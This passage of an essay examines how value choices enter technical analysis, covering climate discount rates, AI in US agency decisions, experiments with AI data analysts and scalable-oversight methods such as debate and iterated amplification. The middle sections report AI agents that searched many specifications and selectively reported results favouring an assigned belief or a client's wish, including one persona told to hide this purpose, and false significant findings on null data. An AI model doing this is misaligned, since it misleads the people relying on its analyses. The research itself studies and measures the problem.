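| Discount rate | 2021 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | not given |
| 3% | $51 | not given |
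| 2.5% | $76 | $120 |
| 2% | not given | $190 |
| 1.5% | not given | $340 |

The headline figure rose from $51 to $190, so a rule that cost $100 per ton prevented would have failed the test in 2021 and passed in 2023. The lower discount rate explains much, but not all, of the increase. At 2.5 per cent, which appears in both columns, the estimate rose from $76 to $120, mainly because the EPA used newer research on climate change and the harm it causes. Someone who rejects the EPA's ethical assumptions could therefore still accept part of the increase.

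Other value choices can change the figure as much as the rate does. The first Trump administration used estimates of about $1 to $7, which applied rates of 3 and 7 per cent and counted only damage inside the United States. Even at 3 per cent, excluding damage abroad removed about six-sevenths of the cost. No climate model can determine whether an American agency should count a flood in Bangladesh. The 2023 estimate did count deaths abroad, but it valued them in proportion to national income, so a death in a poor country added less to the total than one in a rich country.

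On January 20, 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of agencies that estimated the social cost of greenhouse gases, withdrew its estimates and told the EPA to consider abandoning the calculation. He also told agencies to return to the 2003 guidance on discount rates. In May 2025, the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. Its analysis of the repeal put no dollar value on the climate damage.

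Leaving a cost out of a total gives the same result as counting it as zero, even though declining to estimate a cost is different from claiming that it is zero. The 2009 committee had warned about unwritten defaults with this effect, but in this case officials adopted the default openly.

### Where AI fits in an agency's work

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI's proper role depends on which of three kinds of work an agency is doing.

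He is most optimistic about using AI for large numbers of individual decisions under fairly definite criteria, such as disability claims. AI could match facts to criteria, flag unusual files and tell people exactly why the agency refused them. For technical rules, such as air quality standards, he expects AI to make the evidence easier to follow but not to settle scientific disputes. A recent revision of one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation.

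Caputo sees the most danger in decisions that depend on values, such as how much economic disruption to accept in return for lower emissions. He warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system makes a contestable choice look like a neutral technical result and officials can blame the machine for it. In these cases he wants AI to show the trade-offs and who would win or lose, and to leave the decision to democratic institutions.

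One decision can belong to all three categories. An agency might treat a rule on power stations as technical work even though the result depends on a discount rate in an appendix. Caputo's first category has a similar problem. Whether a medical condition meets the legal definition of disability is a mixed question, and deciding thousands of such cases a week doesn't make any of them a calculation.

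In an earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo considered when to delegate decisions about governing AI to AI systems, using criteria drawn from the way Congress delegates power to agencies. Under these criteria, an AI system should have a limited task and a clear principle to follow. People might keep some decisions for themselves, such as those about autonomous weapons. The system should give reasons and follow a procedure that others can check, and people affected by its decisions should be able to comment.

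These criteria help to distinguish two similar-sounding instructions. "Give a person's wellbeing in 2126 the same weight as a person's wellbeing today, and work out the discount rate" gives the system a principle and sets *ρ* to zero, although somebody would still have to settle *η*. "Choose an appropriate discount rate" leaves the main decision to the system.

The paper's example is a threshold for when an AI company must fully evaluate the dangers of its systems. Caputo would let an AI do the research and propose the threshold, perhaps with an accountable human accepting or rejecting it. But setting this threshold, like setting one for a risk score, requires a value judgment, so the AI's proposal would already contain one. The human could also come to approve proposals routinely, as critics said the FCC did with its private administrator's figures.

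### Using AI to find the assumptions

AI could also make agencies' value choices much easier to see. Caputo imagines congressional staff asking an AI system what an agency's cost-benefit analysis depends on. The system would list the value placed on a life, the discount rate and the assumed future without the rule, then show how the result changes under other assumptions. For the $100 regulation, it could report that the benefits exceed the costs only if the discount rate is below about 2.33 per cent. Wagner thought separating science from policy required scientific training, which most policymakers and voters lack. If an AI system could reliably separate the two for anyone who asked, it would remove one of the main obstacles she described.

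Whoever runs the system could still slant it. Caputo notes that an agency's own chatbot might emphasise the benefits of a proposed rule and play down the costs, so he would require the chatbot to present credible alternatives and would have outsiders check samples of its answers. Even a system that nobody has slanted might list the discount rate but fail to mention that the analysis ignores damage abroad. Researchers could measure such omissions by giving the system old rules whose hidden assumptions came out later, in court or in Congress, and counting how many of those assumptions it found.

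For AI that agencies use in their own decisions, Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the official record. It would document what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. It would also record whether human reviewers ever use their power to disagree with its output. Where the system's behaviour depends on a value choice, such as which error rates to tolerate, the agency would have to explain how it made that choice. If an update noticeably changed how many disability claims the system refused, Caputo would treat the update as a change to the rule itself, and the agency would have to announce it.

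Courts would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had passed an independent audit. An audit can establish that a program always applies a 2 per cent discount rate correctly, but not that 2 per cent is the right rate. The presumption must therefore cover only the technical parts, and Wagner's evidence suggests that agencies would be tempted to label as much as possible "technical". Caputo also accepts that if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity, the dossier will only add to the paperwork that already slows agencies down.

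None of this would help much where an agency has stopped making the estimate. The EPA's 2026 analysis applied no discount rate to climate damage, so a system searching for one would find nothing. An outside group could use AI to calculate the missing estimate, but the group would first have to choose a discount rate.

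## AI data analysts given the same data and the same question

A discount rate is a single number that anyone who finds it can dispute, but an analysis of a large dataset can contain dozens of smaller choices, such as which records to drop and which other factors to adjust for. Statisticians call the full set of choices a specification. People who give an AI system a dataset and a question seldom fix the whole specification, so the system makes the remaining choices. Several research groups have run many such analyses to test whether the answers change when the same data comes with a different opinion or request.

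### Human teams disagreed first

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 research teams used the same records to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that the teams' odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 1 would mean skin tone made no difference, so one team found slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players and another found nearly three times the odds.

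In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported on 73 teams that had used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers catalogued the teams' choices in detail, but 95.2 per cent of the variation in their estimates remained unexplained.

Both studies found only a weak link between what researchers believed beforehand and what they reported. George Borjas and Breznau found a clearer link when they re-examined the immigration results in 2026. Researchers who wanted tougher immigration laws tended to conclude that immigration reduces support for welfare, and those who wanted looser laws tended to conclude the opposite.

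These studies could not show what caused the disagreements, because nobody can give a researcher the opposite political view and start the analysis again, and research teams seldom record everything they tried. It is easy to rerun an analysis with an AI system that has been given the opposite view, and to record everything it tries.

### A fixed target and many ways to reach it

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI systems carry out 4,946 complete analyses, using four language models and three datasets. The first dataset was the soccer records. They used the second, from a randomised trial, to test whether AI help slowed programmers down. They used the third, a long series of American election surveys, to test whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Each AI analyst cleaned the data, wrote and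 ran the code, decided whether the results supported the hypothesis, and reported a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one found if there were no real effect.

The researchers fixed the quantity that every analyst had to estimate. For soccer, it was the adjusted difference between dark- and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card. Otherwise, one analyst might report an odds ratio and another a difference in probabilities, and they would seem to disagree only because they had answered different questions. The analysts still had to decide what to adjust for, what to do about players with no skin-tone rating, which kind of regression to run, and how to calculate the standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate.

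Each analyst also received one of five personas. One was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. The other two were told to look for support by searching exhaustively through possible specifications and using whichever defensible methods most favoured the hypothesis. The most extreme persona was also told not to mention this purpose in the report.

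The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming trial between the sceptical persona and the most extreme one. An invented example shows how this can happen even when analysts estimate the same quantity. Two analysts both estimate an effect of 0.5. One calculates a standard error of 0.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The other allows for the same referees appearing many times in the data and gets a standard error of 0.3 and a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. If the second analyst then switches to a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, the p-value halves to just under 0.05 and the verdict changes again, although the estimate is still 0.5.

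Balaji and colleagues examined 204 of the soccer analyses and found that the method of estimating standard errors explained the verdicts better than any other choice.

Another AI system audited every run by reading the whole transcript and the final report. It rejected about a third of the runs, leaving 3,303. It rejected more than half of the runs from the two personas that sought confirmation, compared with a little over a fifth of the runs from the other personas. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support rates but did not close it. An auditor has less reason to reject a good method that happens to suit the hypothesis than to reject a bad method.

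The value choice in this experiment was whether the analyst should weigh the evidence or build a case. Whoever wrote the instructions made that choice, and neither the fixed quantity nor the audit fully kept it from affecting the results. The instructions also described the task as a stress test of how far the data could be pushed, which may have made the models more willing to comply. When only the prior belief changed, with no request to search for support, support rates differed modestly.

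### A belief and a hundred attempts

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect of belief. On the immigration question, they told some AI agents to act as a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare, and told others to act as a scientist with the opposite views. They instructed all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. They ran similar comparisons on whether coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health and gut bacteria affect body weight, with 20 agents for each belief.

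Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it tried ten specifications, looked at the results so far and decided what to try next. After 100 specifications, it picked one as its main finding. The process took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Human teams from the two political camps had differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how far support for welfare shifts when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. The AI agents differed by 2.0 points, which the researchers calculated as 72 per cent of the human gap.

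The agents logged everything, so the researchers could see where the gap came from. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened as they explored. For example, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries, and planned models that would compare each country with itself over time.

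Both reactions are defensible, and the pro-immigration agent's plan didn't reliably produce the answer it favoured, since models of that kind gave negative results somewhat more often. The choice of immigration measure made a bigger difference. Models that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) were much more likely to give a negative result, while those that used the flow (net migration into the country) were much more likely to give a positive one. Pro-immigration agents used flow measures more often and stock measures less often.

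The agents then widened the gap by choosing which results to report. On all four questions, the finding an agent reported was closer to its assigned belief than the average of the agent's last ten results.

To check that the agents weren't just noticing different real patterns, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years. This broke any link between immigration and attitudes, so an unbiased analyst should have found no effect on average. Agents with opposite beliefs still differed by 0.8 points, which can only have come from how they analysed the data. The gap was larger on the real data, probably because stocks and flows really do give results in different directions there, so an agent has more results to choose from.

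Very little of this was visible in the finished reports. A different AI model reviewed all 160 reports and passed 137 (86 per cent), and it passed reports on both sides of each question at similar rates. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority of the three passed 31. The reviewers often disagreed about individual reports, so a pass depends partly on who is checking. Even perfect reviewers would have missed the selection, because they saw only a summary of the chosen specification, not the other 99.

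### Why belief mattered so much in one experiment

The two experiments differed greatly in how much an analyst's belief could affect the result. Bertran and colleagues let each analyst decide how much to explore within an hour. Miao and colleagues required 100 specifications, told the agents to recall their perspective before every round, and then made them choose a single result. Their first-round results, with almost no gap, look much like the modest effect that Bertran's team found. A belief that slightly influences each decision can have a large effect after ten rounds of decisions and a final choice.

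Miao's agents could also choose among six questions about welfare and several measures of immigration, while Bertran's had a fixed quantity to estimate. That can't be the whole explanation, because a gap remained when Miao's team fixed the quantity too. One team also counted verdicts, while the other compared average estimates. Neither team varied the number of rounds separately, so repeated choices are a plausible but untested explanation.

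A third experiment supports this. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to two newer agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, without requiring a series of rounds. When told that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for welfare, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates and verdicts did not detectably change.

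The choice of model also matters. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran Miao's immigration experiment. They got much the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao's team had used. With the later models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the effect of belief disappeared, and no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned politics.

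So the 72 per cent figure describes a model that was out of date by the end of 2026. But newer models' conclusions still depend on what people ask for. Alizadeh's team told some agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. With that instruction, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, though its estimates hardly changed. Codex's share rose only from 3 runs in 20 to 5 in 20.

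Gunsilius and colleagues tested a milder request that a busy office might make. They simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and told the agents that a team needed one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a statistically significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the four agents tested. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If those 18 measurements were independent, an analyst who tested them all would have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck, before trying any subgroups.

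In another test, the researchers wrote to GPT-6-Luna posing as a pro-immigration think tank that wanted a compelling finding for a policy meeting. The agent tried six welfare questions and reported the one about help for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", even though this was the opposite of what the think tank would have liked.

### Which disagreements involve values

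Some of the variation in these experiments has nothing to do with values. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that language models gave different results even when researchers repeated a task with identical settings. A client could therefore get a different result by chance, without anyone having slanted the analysis.

Other disagreements are about method. The immigration survey has about 152,000 respondents from only 46 countries, and everyone surveyed in the same country and year shares one immigration figure. Treating the respondents as 152,000 separate tests of the effect of immigration is a mistake, whatever the analyst's politics, because it makes the standard error far too small. Choosing between two reasonable kinds of regression is harder, but researchers can try both on simulated data where they already know the answer.

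Some choices depend on what the study is for. A minister who is thinking about limiting new arrivals needs to know about flows, while a city that already has many foreign-born residents may care more about stocks. The two measures answer different questions, so neither is more accurate. Combining the six welfare questions into one score means deciding whether housing should count as much as health care. Or suppose that darker-skinned soccer players more often play in defence, where fouls are common. Adjusting for position shows whether referees treat similar players alike, while leaving position out also counts the effect of whatever put those players in defence. A soccer league could reasonably want either answer, and the league should make that choice rather than the analyst.

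A rough test of whether two analysts' dispute is about method is to imagine that they agree on the purpose of the study and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If they would still disagree, the dispute is about method. The test needs both conditions because, as Douglas argued about the dioxin slides, even choosing a method can involve weighing one error against another.

Even a highly technical choice, such as how to calculate a standard error, can also let a value into the result. If an analyst tries four methods and keeps the one that gives the desired verdict, the analyst's wishes have determined the result. Nobody could detect this by inspecting the method, because it would be acceptable if the analyst had chosen it for another reason.

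### Fixing the specification beforehand

The most direct remedy is to settle the specification before anyone sees a result. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written specification of one of the human soccer teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The analysts' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. They still had to fill gaps in the team's description, but their choices didn't change the conclusion. This was only one team's specification, and the analysts' choices might have mattered more with a vaguer one.

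*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for re-examining 324 finance papers with AI agents. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the effect the paper is about. Another agent then sets the list of alternative specifications and the statistical tests before any agent tries any of the alternatives. No agent checks its own work. These rules stop agents from basing their choices on the results, though agents can still choose poorly.

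A rule for what counts as support gives little protection if the AI agent writes it after learning which answer the client wants. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes wrote down such a rule in advance, for instance that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support for the hypothesis. When the instructions asked for supportive results, fewer runs had a rule, and the researchers attribute the change in verdicts mainly to that. But their figures also imply that at least six of the eight runs that did have one declared support.

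Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a complete specification also removes much of the flexibility that makes AI agents useful, such as the ability to notice that a variable doesn't mean what everyone assumed. Even a complete specification doesn't support the strong claim if a programmer, rather than an official, chose between stocks and flows.

### Reporting the whole range of results

Another remedy is to run many defensible analyses and publish all the results. Agents cost so little to run that this is now practical for ordinary studies. From their agents' logs on the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed review. About 71 per cent gave a negative estimate, and the typical effect was small. The middle 95 per cent of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the margin of error that a single analysis would usually report, so a minister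 who saw only one analysis would be far too confident in its result.

But the 71 per cent depends on which models the agents happened to try. If they had tried more models with flows, the figure would have been lower, although nothing about immigration would have changed. Somebody has to decide what to include, as with the ranges that Betz wants scientists to report.

The published record of the analysts' choices may also be incomplete. About a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran's team recovered from the soccer analyses didn't fit the list of decisions they had expected. Balaji and colleagues found that 7 to 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the analysts' code but nowhere in their reports. Bertran's team wants researchers to disclose their exact prompts as well as their code. Readers could then see whether a researcher had asked for a compelling finding, at least if the researcher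 disclosed every attempt.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also propose a number that shows how unusual a reported result is within such a collection. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance in the data would produce a result this extreme. The m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and asks how often a different defensible analysis would do so:

*m* is twice the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, or twice the share with a result at or above it, whichever is smaller.

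Suppose a benefits office reports that stricter checks on job applications get people back to work sooner. Its estimate is 3.1 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. AI agents then produce 200 defensible analyses of the same records, and only 4 of them give a result at least that high. The m-value is 2 × 4/200, or 0.04. If the office's analysis was the right one, chance alone would very rarely produce such a strong result, but hardly any other analysis gives one, so readers have reason to ask why the office chose the analysis it did.

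Suppose somebody adds 100 analyses by agents that favored stricter checks, and 26 are at least as high as the office's result. The count becomes 30 out of 300, and the m-value rises to 0.20. The office's result now looks ordinary, although neither the records nor its report has changed. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value depends on the agents and prompts used, and want researchers to fix and publish these. But choosing which points of view to include is a judgment about which ones deserve consideration.

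Miao and colleagues applied the m-value to 897 results from the human immigration teams, and 13.5 per cent had m-values below 0.05. If the human results had been random draws from the AI collection, about 5 per cent would have. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people and AI agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had tried. When Alizadeh and colleagues compared other agents with 20 of the human teams, they found no two models that matched exactly.

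A small m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong. If most analysts forget that people in the same country share one immigration figure, the analyst who remembers may look like the outlier. A large m-value also doesn't rule out that someone picked a result because it looked good. The finding GPT-6-Luna chose for the think tank had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, even though the agent's log showed that it had chosen the finding this way.

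Gunsilius and colleagues detect that kind of selection by rerunning the same agent with the same prompt on random parts of the data. They measure how often the agent chooses the original analysis overall, and how often it does so when that analysis gives a result at least as strong as the original. GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis behind its unemployment finding when the result was that strong as it was overall. Multiplying the original p-value of 0.0123 by 2.42 gives about 0.03, so the finding remained statistically significant after the correction.

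On the simulated employment programme, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98 per cent to about 5. It took 640 extra runs per analysis, and it relies on the agent describing its own work accurately. When the researchers gave the programme a modest real effect on employment, the corrected test detected it only about half the time, compared with 79 per cent for a test chosen in advance. The correction deals only with luck, so it doesn't help the think tank decide whether attitudes to the unemployed were the right thing to measure.

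## Splitting a task into parts that can be checked

An AI analyst that receives a whole question makes dozens of choices on its own. An office could instead split the question into smaller, separate tasks, which researchers call task decomposition. It could then give the AI the tasks that someone can check and keep those that need a value judgment.

AI safety researchers took up the idea so that people could supervise AI on work too long or difficult for anyone to check as a whole, a problem they call scalable oversight. They did not design their methods to keep value judgments with humans, but each method has to assign those judgments to somebody.

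### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification. A person who can't answer a hard question alone breaks it into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI system, and combines the replies into an overall answer. The AI then learns to produce that answer directly. This makes it slightly better, so the person can use copies of it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

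Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the AI would compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks, and a person would combine the results. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that combining them requires value judgments, such as which risks to accept. At the start, the person makes these judgments and the AI does the rest, as the strong claim requires. But the researchers hope the AI will learn the value judgments along with everything else and eventually help combine the results. The trained AI also answers in a single step and may not follow the person's steps at all, so nobody could trace where a particular value judgment entered.

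Some value judgments also enter much lower in the breakdown. In the paper's outline, comparing the designs' total costs involves weighing immediate costs against distant ones, which includes the subquestion "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences". The answer is essentially the parameter *ρ* in the discount rate, which Stern and Nordhaus set very differently, and a copy of the AI could be the one to choose it.

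The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the other AI needed tens of millions of correct answers. The method can work when somebody already knows how to split the task, but the experiment did not test whether people can split real tasks.

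### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides between them. Each system has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case, so the argument should narrow to something the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a long program, and the other says that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code, and they end up disagreeing about which version is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in theory, the number of checks need only grow with the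 logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a fixed number of checks.

Two systems could argue in the same way about whether the mother in the benefit claim made reasonable efforts. They might agree on her six applications, the shift she refused and her child's age, and dispute only whether she should have asked her brother to babysit. An official would decide that, so a human would still make this value judgment. But the systems choose which disagreement reaches the official. If one of them concedes that six applications were enough, the official may never consider whether they were.

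### Summaries of summaries

The original debate proposal included only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up a more realistic task, summarising books. A program cut a book into passages, and a version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of summaries until it had a single summary of the book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of individual pieces, without reading the whole book. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

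The researchers paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. They also scored lower than the summaries of individual pieces, because mistakes accumulated at each level. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once, and current models can read a whole novel, so these scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

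The problems with splitting depend less on the model. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, which the model summarized as "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance, but someone checking the summary against that passage alone would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build slowly, such as resentment, because each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

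A benefits file can have the same problem. Suppose one page says that a claimant hurt his back in a warehouse, and another, forty pages later, shows that he has applied only for desk jobs. An AI could summarise each page accurately but leave out the injury, and the official would think he was being unreasonably picky about work. How much a detail matters depends on the rest of the file, which someone checking only one part can't see. Wu and colleagues call it an open question which tasks people can split.

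### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Checking the parts also fails if everyone knows that one is wrong but nobody can tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, claiming for each that it contains no factor. To show which of these claims is false, the opponent would have to find a factor, and some encryption relies on how hard that is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments.

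In a proposed solution called prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part, and a human judges the final part.

If one of the ten parts is false, the estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't find the false part either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains little from the trick.

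Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. But an honest prover is only sure of winning if its argument is *stable*, meaning that the chance of the conclusion changing is at most a fixed multiple of the chance that each part is wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever most studies find. The multiple is 4, so if each study has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 20 per cent of the time. An argument with twenty steps that must all hold has a multiple of 20, so with the same error rate it could fail every time, if a different step failed each time. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

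If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects its claim even when it is true. That is a cautious policy for code that might contain a hidden bug. For benefit claims, it could mean refusing money to people who are entitled to it, so somebody would have to decide whether that caution is appropriate. The proof also treats the human's answer to the final question as correct by definition, so it doesn't help resolve a disagreement between two officials about whether the mother should have asked her brother to babysit.

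### What happens when people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Debaters argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Questioning a single AI that argued for one side did not improve accuracy.

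Debate had mixed results when the AI judges were weaker than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but most of the other models did not improve similarly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit.

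Both experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed the answers to score the judges. There is no answer key for whether a mother should have taken a night shift. If an official changed her mind after a debate about it, researchers could not use the same method to tell whether she understood the case better or was swayed by a persuasive debater.

### Delegating only what somebody can verify

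*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes networks in which AI agents pass work to each other and to people. Under its rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can precisely verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the system must keep splitting the task until each part fits an available check, such as a mathematical proof or an automatic test of code.

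This boundary rule rightly allows an agent to delegate adding up the mother's wages. But it might also have allowed Robodebt's averaging, because anyone can check that the division is correct. Verification can show that a result meets its specification, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification is the right one.

An agent that splits up the question of reasonable efforts can verify several parts, such as the number of applications, the hours of the refused shift and the price of childcare at night. It still has to address whether the mother could be expected to pay that much. More facts won't settle this, just as they could not settle whether Rabkin had dealt at arm's length in *Lakeridge*. The agent can give the question to a person, or replace it with one it can verify, such as whether childcare would cost more than half of her wages for the shift. The replacement would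 satisfy the rule, but whoever chose "half" would have made the value judgment.

Tomašev and colleagues do want people to handle some of these questions. They call a task subjective when success depends on preference, as in designing a compelling logo, and say that such tasks typically need a human to specify the values and give repeated feedback. Their system would also mark certain parts of a task for humans. This comes close to the strong claim. But they accept that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide, and they would send unresolved disputes to a panel of human experts or AI agents, so AI could end up making the disputed value judgments.

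Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains of delegation, in which one agent hires a second and the second hires a third. The first agent checks the second's signed report on the third, and the person who started the chain may see none of this. They suggest points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. An agent that stopped to ask whether the £60 from the bicycle counted as income would be doing what the benefits office needs, but it would first have to notice that nobody had decided the question. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without thinking.

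### Three judges and one contract

Even if a system overcomes all of these problems and sends every value question to a person with the authority to answer it, somebody still has to combine the answers. In 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to a problem with this step, now known as the doctrinal paradox.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a common example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, she is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

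| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she break it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has answered both questions and applied the law correctly to the answers. But a majority thinks there was a valid contract, a majority thinks she broke it, and a majority thinks she isn't liable. If the court votes on the two questions and applies the law to the results, which *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) calls the premise-based approach, she loses. If it votes only on liability, the conclusion-based approach, she wins.

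This happened in the US Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). The defendant in a murder case was entitled to a new trial if his confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Five justices thought it was coerced, and five thought its use was not harmless, but only four held both views. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not think it was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding on that point and cast the fifth vote for a new trial.

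A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when questions are connected in this way:

- It works for every combination of views that individual judges could consistently hold.
- It counts every judge equally.
- It decides each statement only from the judges' views on that statement, and treats all statements alike.
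- It always gives a complete set of answers that don't contradict each other.

The case of the three judges shows why. Two of them accept "there was a contract", two accept "she broke it" and two accept "she is not liable". The rule has to treat the statements alike, and each has two votes out of three, so it must either accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the accepted statements contradict each other. If it rejects them, she is liable for breaking a contract that didn't exist.

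Later theorems use slightly different conditions. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) lists equal treatment of individuals, respect for unanimous views and deciding each issue separately, and proposes a method that gives up the last. The premise-based approach gives it up too, because it ignores the judges' votes on liability. The conclusion-based approach gives up a complete set of answers, because the court announces a result without collective reasons. A court could also let one judge decide everything, which would avoid contradictions but not treat the judges equally.

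*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) points out that there can still be a "best rule" once somebody has chosen a measure of performance. Suppose each judge independently has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. If the defendant broke a valid contract, the premise-based approach finds her liable about 80 per cent of the time, and the conclusion-based approach about 70 per cent. If she kept to a valid contract, the premise-based approach wrongly finds her liable about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the conclusion-based approach. So the better rule depends on which mistake is worse, as with the cut-off for a recidivism score.

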